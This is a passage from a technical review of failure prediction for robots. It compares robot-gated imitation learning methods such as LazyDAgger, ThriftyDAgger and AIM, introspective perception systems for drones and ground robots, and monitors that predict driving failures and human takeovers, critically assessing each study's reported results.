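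Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking and running robots, with a trained controller as the expert. It needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer handovers than SafeDAgger and learned at least as good a policy. On the third robot, SafeDAgger asked for far fewer expert actions but learned a worse policy. LazyDAgger had the lower total burden there only if a handover took longer than 7.6 actions. Removing the noise made the policy worse on all three robots, and using the classifier's prediction to decide when to return control made it worse on two.

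They also ran a physical test in which a robot arm had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The policy no longer learned during this test, so the result depends directly on the switching rule. The policy alone failed in all ten trials. With SafeDAgger's rule it succeeded in two, with 53 handovers and 34 human actions in total. With LazyDAgger's rule it succeeded in eight, with 21 handovers and 43 human actions. If a handover takes as long as L actions, the burdens are 53L + 34 for SafeDAgger and 21L + 43 for LazyDAgger, so LazyDAgger's is lower when L is more than about 0.28.

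The main difference in the cloth task was that LazyDAgger checked the true deviation before returning control. Hoque and colleagues set β_R equal to β_H and added no noise, so neither a gap between thresholds nor noise can explain this improvement.

The cloth trials also give some idea of how often the classifier misses, which Zhang and Cho did not report. Five of the 20 trials failed because the classifier did not request help although the true deviation was high. These misses account for both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight. A better rule for returning control does not help when the classifier fails to call the expert.

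### ThriftyDAgger: separate scores for novelty and risk

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the deviation classifier with two scores, one for novelty and one for the risk of failing the task. The novelty score is the variance among five policies, each trained on a different random sample of the expert's data.

The risk score comes from a network Q that estimates the probability of reaching the goal if the policy stays in control. Its training target for a state s and action a is

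1, if s is a goal state

γ × Q(next state, policy's action there), otherwise

and the risk is 1 − Q. The target uses the network's own estimate for the next state, so over many updates the value 1 spreads backwards from the goal along the paths that lead to it. Paths that never reach the goal receive no such value. The discount γ is 0.9999. A policy certain to succeed in 100 steps would therefore have Q = 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.99, and a risk of 0.01. The network learns from the human's demonstrations and interventions and from test runs of the policy, some of which fail. It is thus a failure predictor trained on task outcomes.

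The switching rule combines the scores as follows:

- The robot requests help if novelty exceeds δ_h or risk exceeds β_h.
- It resumes control if the true deviation is below δ_r and risk is below β_r.

High novelty is enough to trigger a request, so the risk score affects requests only in familiar states. Hoque and colleagues designed it this way because they trust the risk score, their failure predictor, only near the states it was trained on.

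Tuning LazyDAgger's thresholds requires repeated experiments, which take up the expert's time. In ThriftyDAgger, the user instead sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help. With a budget of 1%, the thresholds for requesting help, δ_h and β_h, are each set to the value exceeded in only 1% of the states the policy has visited. The thresholds for handing back control are the average deviation in states the expert has visited and the median risk.

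This budget limits how often the robot requests help, but not how long the human stays in control after each request. In the main simulated experiment, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, both near the 1% target. But the human performed 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps, because the average intervention lasted about 49 actions.

### The peg, the cable and the user study

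In that experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a fixed cylinder. Each method started from the same 30 human demonstrations. After training, Hoque and colleagues ran each policy 100 times alone and 20 times with help available. They also tested two reduced versions of ThriftyDAgger, one without the novelty score and one without the risk score.

| System | What triggers a request | Success alone | Success with help | Requests in the 20 assisted attempts |
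|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | predicted deviation | 24/100 | 17/20 | 81 |
| LazyDAgger | predicted deviation | 48/100 | 11/20 | 30 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | risk | 49/100 | 12/20 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | novelty | 49/100 | 18/20 | 30 |
| ThriftyDAgger | novelty or risk | 73/100 | 20/20 | 27 |
| HG-DAgger | human judgment | 57/100 | 20/20 | 23 |

In the assisted attempts, the full system did as well as a person watching the robot, and its policy was the best of the six when running alone.

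A physical surgical robot had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. The policy trained by behavior cloning failed all 15 attempts. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 and HG-DAgger's in 10, and both succeeded in all 15 with help. A difference of two attempts is weak evidence of which is better, but the results suggest that the robot's requests were about as useful as interventions chosen by a person. Hoque and colleagues did not test the deviation classifiers or the reduced versions on this robot.

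Ten people also supervised three simulated robots at once, on the ring task, while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, against 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants intervened 7.9 times with ThriftyDAgger, 10.0 with LazyDAgger and 22.1 with SafeDAgger, and found 33.0, 20.9 and 17.7 pairs of cards respectively. With HG-DAgger they had to watch all the robots and had no time for the game, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. Participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more frustrating than the other two, probably because HG-DAgger required constant watching and SafeDAgger kept interrupting them.

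### Removing one score at a time

The reduced versions provide some of the most direct evidence on novelty and failure prediction, since everything else about the system stays the same. Their assisted attempts can also be compared with LazyDAgger's. All three policies succeeded 48% or 49% of the time alone, so about 10 of 20 attempts should succeed without help. With help, 11 of 20 succeeded when LazyDAgger's predicted deviation triggered the requests, 12 when risk did, and 18 when novelty did. Novelty and predicted deviation led to the same number of requests, so the requests triggered by novelty apparently came at better moments.

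Twenty attempts is a small sample for this comparison, and the difference between novelty and risk falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06, Fisher's exact test). The three policies fail equally often but may fail in different ways. The risk score triggered only 12 requests, so a lower threshold might have caught more failures. SafeDAgger's classifier did help a much weaker policy reach 17 successes, but it needed 81 requests.

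Hoque and colleagues emphasize only the success rate, which fell from 73% to 49% when they removed either the novelty or the risk score, and they conclude that both scores are critical. But the full system also collected more human actions during training: 4,153, compared with 2,555 for the version without novelty and 936 for the version without risk. Some of its advantage could come from having more examples.

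On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, the full system's policy succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, LazyDAgger's in 40, the version without risk in 31, and the version without novelty in 8. More data can't explain why novelty alone did better than risk alone, because the version without novelty had collected more than twice as many human actions as the version without risk (1,922 and 841). LazyDAgger's learned deviation signal, combined with a good return rule, also trained a better policy than either score alone.

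The risk score may matter more for deciding when to hand back control than for deciding when to ask for help. In the ring task, removing it cut the average intervention from about 49 actions to 11, because the expert no longer had to continue until the policy was likely to succeed. Hoque and colleagues did not try a version that used the risk score only for handing back control, which would have tested this.

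These experiments also used the same ring and cylinder throughout, with no new objects or tasks, and the policy reached most of the unfamiliar states through its own mistakes. That setting favors novelty detection, because leaving the expert's path and failing tend to coincide there.

### When experts disagree with each other

The variance among several policies' actions is an imperfect measure of novelty. If an expert sometimes goes left around an obstacle and sometimes right, some of the policies may learn one route and some the other. Their actions then disagree even though their training data covers the situation well. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) proposes a measure that avoids this problem for diffusion policies, which generate actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

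Their method adds fresh noise to the action the policy generated, has the network predict that noise or a related quantity, and measures the prediction error. The error tends to be low for any action that resembles the training data in that situation, whether it goes left or right. In most of the tasks, the robot requests help after one error, or two in a row, above the 99th percentile of errors on the training data. The method needs no failure labels, so it is a kind of novelty detector.

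Lee and colleagues tested how well such requests predict task failure, using policies that succeeded about half the time. They compared their method with EnsembleDAgger's variance and with ThriftyDAgger, which adds the learned risk score. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, they trained the policy on data from one expert, and then from two experts who rotated the block in opposite directions. With one expert, the variance caught every failure but raised a false alarm in 89% of successes. With two experts, it caught only 29% of failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that disagreement in the training data had made the variance insensitive to unfamiliar states. Adding the risk score raised the share of failures caught to 58%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 34%.

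Averaged over stacking and the two versions of pushing, balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the diffusion error and 0.57 for both of the other methods, so the learned risk score added nothing on average. Both of the other methods look even worse on a fourth task, plugging in a charger, but their published accuracies on that task are inconsistent with their hit and false-alarm rates and are best ignored. The results show that the choice of novelty measure matters a lot, and that ensemble variance may be a weak baseline for judging failure predictors.

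Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* that variable experts also cause problems for methods that rely on deviation from the expert. Their system, RND-DAgger, requests help when the random network distillation error is high, and returns control after the state has looked familiar for a set number of consecutive steps. They compared it with a version of LazyDAgger that uses the true deviation in place of the classifier. In a 3D maze, RND-DAgger's policy reached the goal in 72% of attempts and LazyDAgger's in 58%, with about the same number of handovers. In a racing game, the two policies were equally good, but RND-DAgger needed 368 handovers and LazyDAgger needed 3,437. RND-DAgger's minimum intervention length probably accounts for part of this reduction, since it reduces handovers whatever the trigger. On HalfCheetah,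 where the expert behaves consistently, LazyDAgger needed fewer than half as many handovers as RND-DAgger, although its policy scored slightly lower.

### Predicting deviation ahead of time

The best result for a learned deviation signal comes from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025). The system, AIM, trains a network to score state-action pairs. The target is −1 for the expert's action, and +1 for the policy's action if it deviates from the expert's by more than a threshold. A second training objective ties each score to the discounted highest score available in the next state, so a state that tends to lead to deviations should score high before any deviation occurs. The robot requests help when the score is in the top 5% of those for states it has visited.

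Cai and colleagues tested AIM in a driving simulator, with the same limit of 2,000 expert steps for every method. On roads held out from training, AIM's policy completed 82% of trips, close to the expert's 84%. EnsembleDAgger's policy completed 60% and ThriftyDAgger's 58%. In a simple grid world with doors, the figures were 63% for AIM, 38% for EnsembleDAgger and 42% for ThriftyDAgger, and AIM used only about 400 expert steps. In one example from the driving runs, the variance stayed low when the car in front suddenly turned right, even though the expert would have intervened. Later in training, it was high in a curve that the policy could already handle.

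AIM's advantage seems to come from looking ahead. Without the second objective, its policy completed only 57% of trips, no better than the two older methods. The deviation rules judged only the current action, which could also help explain why they did so badly in the earlier experiments. All the experts in Cai and colleagues' tests were trained networks, though. The success rates show that AIM collected useful training data, but they measure the finished policy and not the alarms, so they don't show how many failures AIM would catch on a robot in use.

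### When the expert changes strategy

A deviation signal can also detect a change that no novelty detector would pick up. In a test from *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm has learned to wipe a line off a board with a straight stroke, and the expert then switches to a zigzag. The board looks the same, so the input isn't new, but the policy's actions are now wrong.

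Their system, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the policy predicts and adjusts its width q whenever the expert gives feedback:

new q = old q + (γ/p) × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the accepted miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of getting feedback at that step. With α at 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it. Dividing by p makes up for the steps without feedback. The robot requests help when the interval becomes too wide.

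After the expert changed strategy, ConformalDAgger requested more labels than EnsembleDAgger and learned the new behavior faster. ConformalDAgger can detect the change only after receiving some feedback, so it also lets the expert step in unprompted. Its long-run miss rate is guaranteed to approach α for any sequence of situations, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot runs are finite, and the guarantee offers little assurance about the first few steps after a change.

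## Introspective perception: forecasting vision errors on drones and ground robots

SafeDAgger and its successors need an expert whose actions they can compare with the policy's. Perception errors are easier to record because a second sensor can supply the labels. Roboticists use the term introspective perception for models that learn from these records to predict when a vision system will make errors.

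An early example came from outside robotics. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from an image alone whether a vision system would succeed on it. They tested the idea on image classification and segmentation. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues applied the same idea to a small drone flying through dense forest.

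### Predicting depth errors from the image alone

The drone navigates with a single forward-facing camera. Its depth system compares successive images to estimate distances and builds a local 3D map. A planner then checks 78 candidate flight paths, each 5 meters long, against the map and picks the best one. If the map is wrong, a path that hits a tree may look clear.

Daftry and colleagues score the depth system's performance on an image as

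y = candidate paths judged correctly / all candidate paths

where the judgment is whether a path would end in a collision. If the depth system misjudges 13 of the 78 paths, y is 65/78, or 0.83. The correct answers come from a stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views taken at the same moment. During the data-collection flights, Daftry and colleagues evaluated the paths with both maps, so nobody had to label images by hand.

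This target is closer to the drone's task than plain depth error, since it leaves out mistakes in parts of the scene that no path comes near. But judging a clear path blocked lowers y as much as judging a blocked path clear, and only the second mistake can cause a crash. The stereo labels can also be wrong, because strong glare can affect all the cameras at once. If both maps are wrong in the same way, the image will be labeled as fine.

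The predictor consists of two convolutional networks and a linear support vector machine. One network takes a single frame, and the other takes optical flow, the estimated motion of each pixel, over several consecutive frames. The support vector machine is trained to predict performance from a weighted sum of the two networks' features. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less reliable images. Daftry and colleagues had too little forest data to train the networks from scratch, so they first trained them on general photographs and on videos of human actions.

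Because the predictor doesn't use the depth map, it can reject an image before the depth system processes it, and the same design works for any vision system whose errors can be recorded. Daftry and colleagues argue that recognizing a difficult image may be feasible even when interpreting it correctly isn't. Zhang and Cho similarly argue that telling safe states from unsafe ones is simpler than driving. However, the predictor can't catch an error that leaves no trace in the image, such as a bad estimate of the drone's own movement that began several seconds earlier.

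### Rejected images and test flights

Daftry and colleagues collected 60,000 forest images with stereo depth in summer and winter, at several locations with different tree densities. They trained on 50,000 and tested on the other 10,000, keeping continuous sequences together because a random split would have put nearly identical neighboring frames in both sets.

To test the predictor, they sorted the images by predicted reliability, accepted only the most reliable share, and plotted the mean depth error of the accepted images against the size of that share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had proposed this kind of curve. With a good predictor, the error starts low and rises as the system accepts more images, whereas a useless predictor gives a flat curve.

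Daftry and colleagues compared the predictor with the depth system's own uncertainty, measured by the average variance of its depth estimates. The predictor ranked the images better. They repeated the test with two other depth methods, a neural network and a nonlinear regression. For the regression, which had larger errors, the variance was hardly better than chance, while the predictor remained useful.

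The predictor may have outperformed the variance because of its training labels, and not because the image is more informative than the depth system's output. It learned from 50,000 examples of the depth system's performance, while the variance was computed without any. Daftry and colleagues did not train a predictor on the depth system's output, so their comparison does not separate the two explanations. They suggest combining the predictor with the variance where a robot can compute both.

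In the flight tests, the drone flew at 1.5 meters per second on a light tether, which regulations required. Whenever the score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways or vertically without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the images became more reliable. With the predictor, it flew over 1,000 meters on average before the pilot had to prevent a crash. This was farther than without the predictor, and the difference was larger in dense forest. The paper lists about one tree per 144 square meters for the dense areas and one per 36 for the sparse ones, but these figures are probably swapped.

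The flights show that the whole system helped, but not how much of the benefit came from well-timed alarms. Daftry and colleagues designed the emergency movements to deal with fast rotation and bad exposure, two known weaknesses of the depth system. They did not test whether making the same movements at random times might also have prevented some crashes. Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017), in *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight*, later trained a classifier to choose the recovery movement.

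Some alarms coincided with overexposed images and others with sudden rotations, both of which plausibly cause depth errors. The alarm also fired over open ground, which Daftry and colleagues describe as a previously unseen scenario. This is only an anecdote, although people sometimes cite such examples as evidence that failure predictors generalize. The drone took no reference measurements during these flights, so nobody knows whether the depth system was wrong there. Nor do we know how many other unfamiliar scenes triggered no alarm.

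### Labels from a depth camera

A single score for the whole image can tell a robot to stop, but not which way to turn. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, predict errors for each region of the image instead. Their ground robot detects obstacles with a pair of ordinary cameras, and a Kinect depth camera supplies the labels. For each point on a grid in front of the robot, both systems check whether the ground is clear within 10 centimeters. There are four possible results:

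- Both find an obstacle (true positive).
- Both find clear ground (true negative).
- Only the stereo system finds an obstacle (false positive).
- Only the depth camera finds an obstacle (false negative).

The robot then cuts out the image patch around that point and stores it with its label. A convolutional network learns to predict which of the four results a patch will produce, and applying it across an image gives a map of likely errors. It helps a planner to distinguish the two kinds of error, because a false positive makes the robot take a detour or get stuck, while a false negative can make it hit something.

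Only the robots that collect training data need the expensive sensor. The rest of a fleet can use the trained predictor with cheap cameras. The predictor can't be more accurate than its labels, though. The Kinect works poorly in sunlight, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor data only when there was little sun. A laser scanner would avoid this problem but cost more.

Rabiee and Biswas drove the robot for 1.4 kilometers through several buildings and over asphalt, concrete and tile, which gave about 6 million patches. Accuracy averaged about 90% over the four classes. They also ran each patch through the network 20 times with dropout and measured how much the predictions varied. After they discarded the 30% of patches with the most variation, accuracy on the rest exceeded 96%. They expect this filter to help with new kinds of input, which seems reasonable, but they didn't test it. They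 split the data by driving session, and every type of terrain in the test set also appears in the training set.

One of their examples shows an advantage over novelty detection. They trained a separate predictor for another stereo method and compared the two on the same scene. Both stereo methods mistook a reflection on the floor for an obstacle, but only one missed a blank wall. Each predictor correctly predicted its own method's errors. A novelty detector that compared the images with earlier ones would have given both methods the same score.

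### Labels from consistency over time

Robots also need to know where they are, and many use visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) for this. It finds distinctive points in each image, matches them across frames, and uses the matches to estimate the camera's movement and a 3D map of the points. Wrong matches can make the robot lose track of its position. *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) trains a network to predict which parts of an image will give bad matches.

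The training labels come from the SLAM system itself. Once it has estimated the camera's position and the map, it can calculate where each map point should appear in the image. The difference between that location and the one where it actually found the point is the reprojection error ε. The label is

c = εᵀ Σ⁻¹ ε

where Σ describes the error that is normal for a point found at that image scale. The formula has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance used in novelty detection, but here it measures the system's error and not the unfamiliarity of the input. Rabiee and Biswas normalize these values and interpolate between the points to get a label for the whole image. If the estimated camera position is itself wrong, the labels will be too, so they use a laser scanner to find such frames and leave them out.

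Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, later described both ways of getting labels in one framework. In each case, the error is the gap between the vision system's estimate and a better one. The better estimate can come from another sensor or from a slower program that analyzes the recordings afterwards. It can also come from the same system at a later time. After seeing an object from several positions, a robot can revise its earlier estimate, calculate what it should have seen at each moment, and compare that with what it reported. This method requires later estimates to be more accurate than earlier ones, and it may never reveal mistakes that the system makes consistently.

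Both methods produce many training examples without a crash. A point on the robot's moving shadow often gives a large reprojection error, but usually enough other points are good to keep the robot on track. The robot gets lost when most of the points lie on the shadow, and by then the network has learned that shadows are unreliable. This partly answers the objection that failure predictors need dangerous training data, at least for failures that build up from small, common errors.

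IV-SLAM has no alarm. It looks for fewer points in regions with a high predicted cost and gives the points it does find there less influence. When it estimates the camera's position, it penalizes small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad matches don't dominate. The predicted cost, a number c between 0 and 1, sets the parameter that separates the two:

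δ = δ_max × (1 − c) / (1 + c)

A point with a predicted cost of 0 keeps the full limit, δ_max. The limit falls to a third of δ_max at a cost of 0.5 and to zero at a cost of 1, where the point has no effect.

Rabiee and Biswas added this to ORB-SLAM, a widely used SLAM system that already has several filters for bad matches. They used 7 kilometers of recordings from a robot on a university campus and 60 kilometers of simulated driving, with part of each set used for training. In test sessions under the same range of conditions as the training sessions, the mean distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 meters on the campus, and the position error fell by 36%. In simulation, the distance rose from 313 to 450 meters.

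The benefit was much smaller on two public datasets, because failure prediction helps little where the original system rarely fails. Each recording was tested with a network trained on the others. On KITTI, a collection of car recordings, the average position error was 0.77% with and without the predictor. On EuRoC, which has recordings from a small drone, the error fell from 5.64% to 4.74%, but about 70% of this improvement came from one of the eleven recordings.

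Acting on a prediction can also do harm, even when the prediction is correct. On two of the simulated routes, IV-SLAM lost track more often than plain ORB-SLAM. During fast turns, it rejected unreliable points on the asphalt but couldn't find enough others to replace them. ORB-SLAM kept the unreliable points and kept tracking, although with large errors.

### From vision errors to navigation failures

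A robot that predicts vision errors still has to work out which of them matter for its task. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, split the prediction into two steps. If z is the camera image and φ stands for the features linked to vision errors, the probability of a navigation failure is

p(failure | z) = ∫ p(failure | φ) p(φ | z) dφ

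p(φ | z) is the distribution of vision errors φ given the image z, and the robot can learn it from plentiful depth-camera labels. p(failure | φ) is the probability that the drive fails given those errors. Examples of failures are scarce, but this second term is simpler to learn because it depends on the vision errors rather than the whole image.

An IVOA-style network selects the image patches that are likely to cause depth errors. Two more networks receive only these patches. One takes all of them in their original positions on an otherwise blank image, which preserves their location relative to the robot. The other processes them one at a time to identify a possible cause of failure. The system predicts a failure only if the outputs of both networks support it. To provide training labels for these two networks, a person signals each failure during the training drives, and the patches from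 shortly before it are labeled as examples of that failure.

The robot uses the predictions to plan routes. Its map consists of locations joined by edges, and for each edge it keeps a belief about how likely it is to fail there. With l for the logarithm of the odds of failure, and p for the failure probability predicted on the current pass, the update is

new l = old l + log(p / (1 − p)) − initial l

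Suppose the robot initially estimates a 1% chance of failure on an edge. A prediction of 70% raises the estimate to 70%, and the same prediction on a second pass raises it to 99.8%. The rule treats the passes as independent evidence. This probably makes the robot overconfident, since the same wall in the same light is likely to produce the same false alarm twice. The planner then chooses the route with the lowest expected time, including the time needed to recover from failures.

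Rabiee and colleagues tested the system in three environments not used in training. They compared it with a planner that counts past failures on each edge, and so learns to avoid a place only after failing there. Catastrophic failures, such as collisions, are those after which the robot can't continue even with help.

| Test environment | Tasks | Completed, with predictor | Completed, with failure counts | Catastrophic failures avoided, with predictor | Catastrophic failures avoided, with failure counts |
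|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

In the simulated city, the robot that used the predictor also avoided 61 of 63 less serious failures, such as stopping for an obstacle that wasn't there, and the robot that used failure counts avoided 52. Routes chosen with the predictor took about as long as routes chosen by a planner that knew the true failure probabilities in advance.

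These are some of the better results for failure prediction in new places. But the baseline was easy to beat, because a planner that only counts failures has no data on a place it hasn't visited. Rabiee and colleagues did not compare their system with a novelty detector, which could also have warned of strange obstacles before the first collision. The tests on the real robot also included only 31 tasks.

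In a more direct test of generalization, Rabiee and colleagues used the same simulated drives to train a single network to predict navigation failures from the raw image. It did about as well as the two-step system on new drives through the training environment, but much worse in a new environment. They conclude that predicting vision errors first helps the predictor generalize. This fits the idea that reflections and blank walls cause trouble everywhere, unlike the overall look of a place where the robot once crashed.

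But the two-step system also learned from the depth-camera labels, which the single network didn't use, and it required two networks to agree. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. In the new simulated environment, the two-step system correctly identified only a little over 70% of each kind of failure. Most of its errors involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples.

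*ActLoc* (2025) also uses predictions of vision performance in planning. A network predicts how well a robot will determine its position for each direction its camera could point. The planner then turns the camera toward the more useful views along a given route, so the robot can avoid an expected error without stopping or changing its path.

### A comparison with ensembles in a new neighborhood

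IVOA and IV-SLAM predict the errors of conventional vision programs. When the vision system is a neural network, an ensemble or dropout can also estimate its uncertainty directly, as EnsembleDAgger and DropoutDAgger do for policies.

Rabiee and Biswas compared these methods in a driving simulator on GA-Net, a network that estimates depth from stereo images. They trained GA-Net and the failure predictor in a simulated city, then tested them on new routes through the city and in a residential neighborhood that neither had seen. A pixel counted as a failure if its estimated depth was off by more than 1 meter. The ensemble had three networks, and dropout used three runs.

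They report recall, which normally means the hit rate. But dropout without tuning flagged almost no pixels and still had a recall of 0.50. The figures must therefore be averages over failed and correct pixels, which is the same as balanced accuracy:

| Method | Familiar city | New neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 0.870 | 0.816 |
| Average of three failure predictors | not tested | 0.831 |
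| Ensemble, tuned | 0.853 | 0.827 |
| Dropout, tuned | 0.800 | 0.812 |
| Ensemble, not tuned | 0.572 | 0.500 |
| Dropout, not tuned | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The failure predictor performed best in the city, but its performance dropped more than the tuned ensemble's in the new neighborhood, leaving it slightly behind. Averaging three failure predictors restored the lead. The differences among the best methods are small, and one new simulated neighborhood isn't enough to show which generalizes best. The failure predictor clearly generalized to some extent, since its balanced accuracy was still far above chance.

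Tuning mattered much more than the choice of method. It meant adjusting one number, the assumed spread of each network's own predictions, to fit the errors on the training data. Without tuning, the ensemble and dropout were badly overconfident and no better than chance in the new neighborhood. The successful rivals therefore also used a record of past errors, though far less of it than the failure predictor did, and the experiment provides little evidence about detectors that use none.

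Rabiee and Biswas put more weight on another measure, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted error probabilities match the actual errors. The failure predictor outperformed the ensemble and dropout on it in both environments. This measure is relevant to a planner that weighs risks, while the figures in the table are more relevant to an alarm with a fixed threshold.

The failure predictor also took only 17 milliseconds per image and 17 megabytes of memory, compared with 245 milliseconds and 222 megabytes for the ensemble. The gap is smaller for the whole system, because the robot has to run GA-Net once in any case. If the ensemble's three networks take equal time, one GA-Net run takes about 82 milliseconds. GA-Net and the failure predictor together would then take about 99 milliseconds, and the ensemble would take about two and a half times as long.

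Rabiee and Biswas address the worry that a failure predictor may fail on the same images as the network it monitors. They argue that the predictor has an easier task, since it only has to notice that an image is too dark, not estimate depth in it. This is a good answer when the image lacks information, but it is less convincing for a clear image of an unfamiliar object, where nothing in the image itself indicates that the depth network will get it wrong.

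Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that their predictor is prone to errors on inputs unlike its training data. They mainly address this by continuing to collect labels wherever the robots work, so that few places stay unfamiliar for long. This makes generalization less important, but the robot still needs protection during its first hours in a new building. The predictor also needs retraining whenever the vision system changes, although they expect small updates to require only a little more training.

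*Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection* (Humt, Lee and Triebel, 2020) proposes an alternative to failure predictors. The method estimates a range of plausible values for a trained network's weights and averages the predictions over that range. On a standard set of small images, this reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 4.57 to 0.18 percentage points. The method needs no second model, but it uses labelled images to choose its settings. Humt and colleagues tested it on image classification, not on a robot, so it is unclear how it would compare with a failure predictor in a new environment.

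### Recent predictors for driving

Recent work has moved from the raw image to the vision network's internal features. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) predicts whether an object detector has missed at least one road user in an image. It uses four of the detector's layers and learns how much weight to give each one, whereas earlier predictors of this kind mostly used the last feature layer.

On KITTI, LFA's ROC-AUC was 0.91 for DETR and 0.84 for Faster R-CNN, against 0.85 and 0.74 for a predictor that used only the detector's confidence scores. On BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset, the two predictors performed about equally, with both at 0.80 for DETR and LFA at 0.72 against 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. A higher ROC-AUC also didn't always mean fewer missed errors. For DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the images with errors at the chosen threshold, while a simpler method that read only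 the last layer missed 6%.

Keser and Knoll trained and tested each predictor on the same dataset, so these figures don't measure performance in unfamiliar conditions. Such predictors may not transfer well, because the most useful signs of error seem to depend on the data. For Faster R-CNN, LFA gave the most weight to the second layer on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared failure prediction with novelty detection on the same features. They studied LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes around a car from its camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were more than half a meter from the true ones on average. The novelty detector was a statistical model of how the features were distributed in the training data, and the failure predictor was a small network.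 This table gives the ROC-AUC over 4,439 frames:

| What the monitor reads | Novelty detector | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Image features from the road area | 0.679 | 0.753 |
| Features of the scene from above | 0.729 | 0.773 |
| Both sets of features | not tested | 0.780 |
| The predicted lanes | not tested | 0.825 |

Failure labels improved the ranking for both sets of features, by 0.07 and 0.04. This comparison is cleaner than most because the monitors used the same features and were tested on the same frames. However, the training and test frames came from a single dataset, and a novelty detector helps least when few inputs are new. Advani and colleagues also excluded frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one, which may include some of the worst failures.

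The most accurate monitor used LaneSegNet's output, including the lanes' shapes and confidence scores, without its internal features. Adding those features did not clearly improve accuracy. The result was similar for VAD, a network that plans a car's path. A predictor that used VAD's internal planning features had a ROC-AUC of 0.868, while one that used the planned path, the driving command and the car's motion reached 0.924.

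This seems to conflict with Daftry and colleagues' finding that the image was more informative than the depth system's output. The results probably differ because Daftry and colleagues used the output's variance directly, whereas Advani and colleagues trained a predictor on the output and its past errors. With such training, a system's output can apparently reveal a lot about its mistakes, so a predictor that uses only the image may lose useful information in exchange for an earlier warning.

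## Forecasting human takeovers in cars and robot arms

Companies that test self-driving cars usually put a safety driver behind the wheel and record every takeover, which engineers call a disengagement. Collecting these records takes almost no extra effort, and they cover the whole system, including perception, planning and control. But they are good training labels for a failure predictor only if people tend to take over when the policy is about to fail.

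### Comparing a driving model with a human driver

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) used labels from recordings of ordinary human driving, without any takeovers. The researchers trained a network to predict the driver's steering angle and speed from camera images and the car's recent motion. A moment counts as a failure if either prediction is too far from what the driver did. This is a deviation label like SafeDAgger's, but it includes speed, so it can detect when a model steers correctly but fails to brake.

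The failure predictor learns to predict whether such an error is happening now or will happen within the next two seconds. It is therefore trained to give at most two seconds of warning, and an alarm can be correct even if it comes only as the error occurs.

Hecker and colleagues split about 150,000 recorded sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on one part and the failure predictor on another, and tested both on the third. This avoids a problem with SafeDAgger, whose classifier learned partly from examples the policy had already trained on. But all three parts come from the same Swiss dataset, so the test gives little evidence of how either model would perform in new regions.

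In the test, a human took over the scenes with the highest predicted risk. Hecker and colleagues compared this with handing over at regular intervals and reported the difference as a percentage gain in safety. The largest gains only make sense as ratios of the failures that remain. If the human drives 25% of the time at regular intervals, about 75% of failures should remain. With the predictor, the reported gains imply the following:

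| Error that counts as a failure | Reported gain in safety | Failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 5° or 2 km/h | 19% | about 63% |
| 7° or 3 km/h | 65% | about 46% |
| 10° or 5 km/h | 154% | about 30% |

Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recordings matters more under the strictest definition. Another likely reason is that small errors are more common than large ones, so even a perfect predictor could cover only a smaller share of them with the same amount of human driving.

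The predictor also predicted failures better than the driving model's own uncertainty, estimated with dropout. However, some of the failures it learned to predict were probably harmless. The driving model often erred at intersections, partly because it wasn't given the planned route and so could not predict which way the driver would turn.

### Disengagements of BMW's test cars

*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used real disengagements that BMW research vehicles recorded over three months. Its network takes the car's state and the number of objects the car has detected as input, and needs no access to the driving software. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

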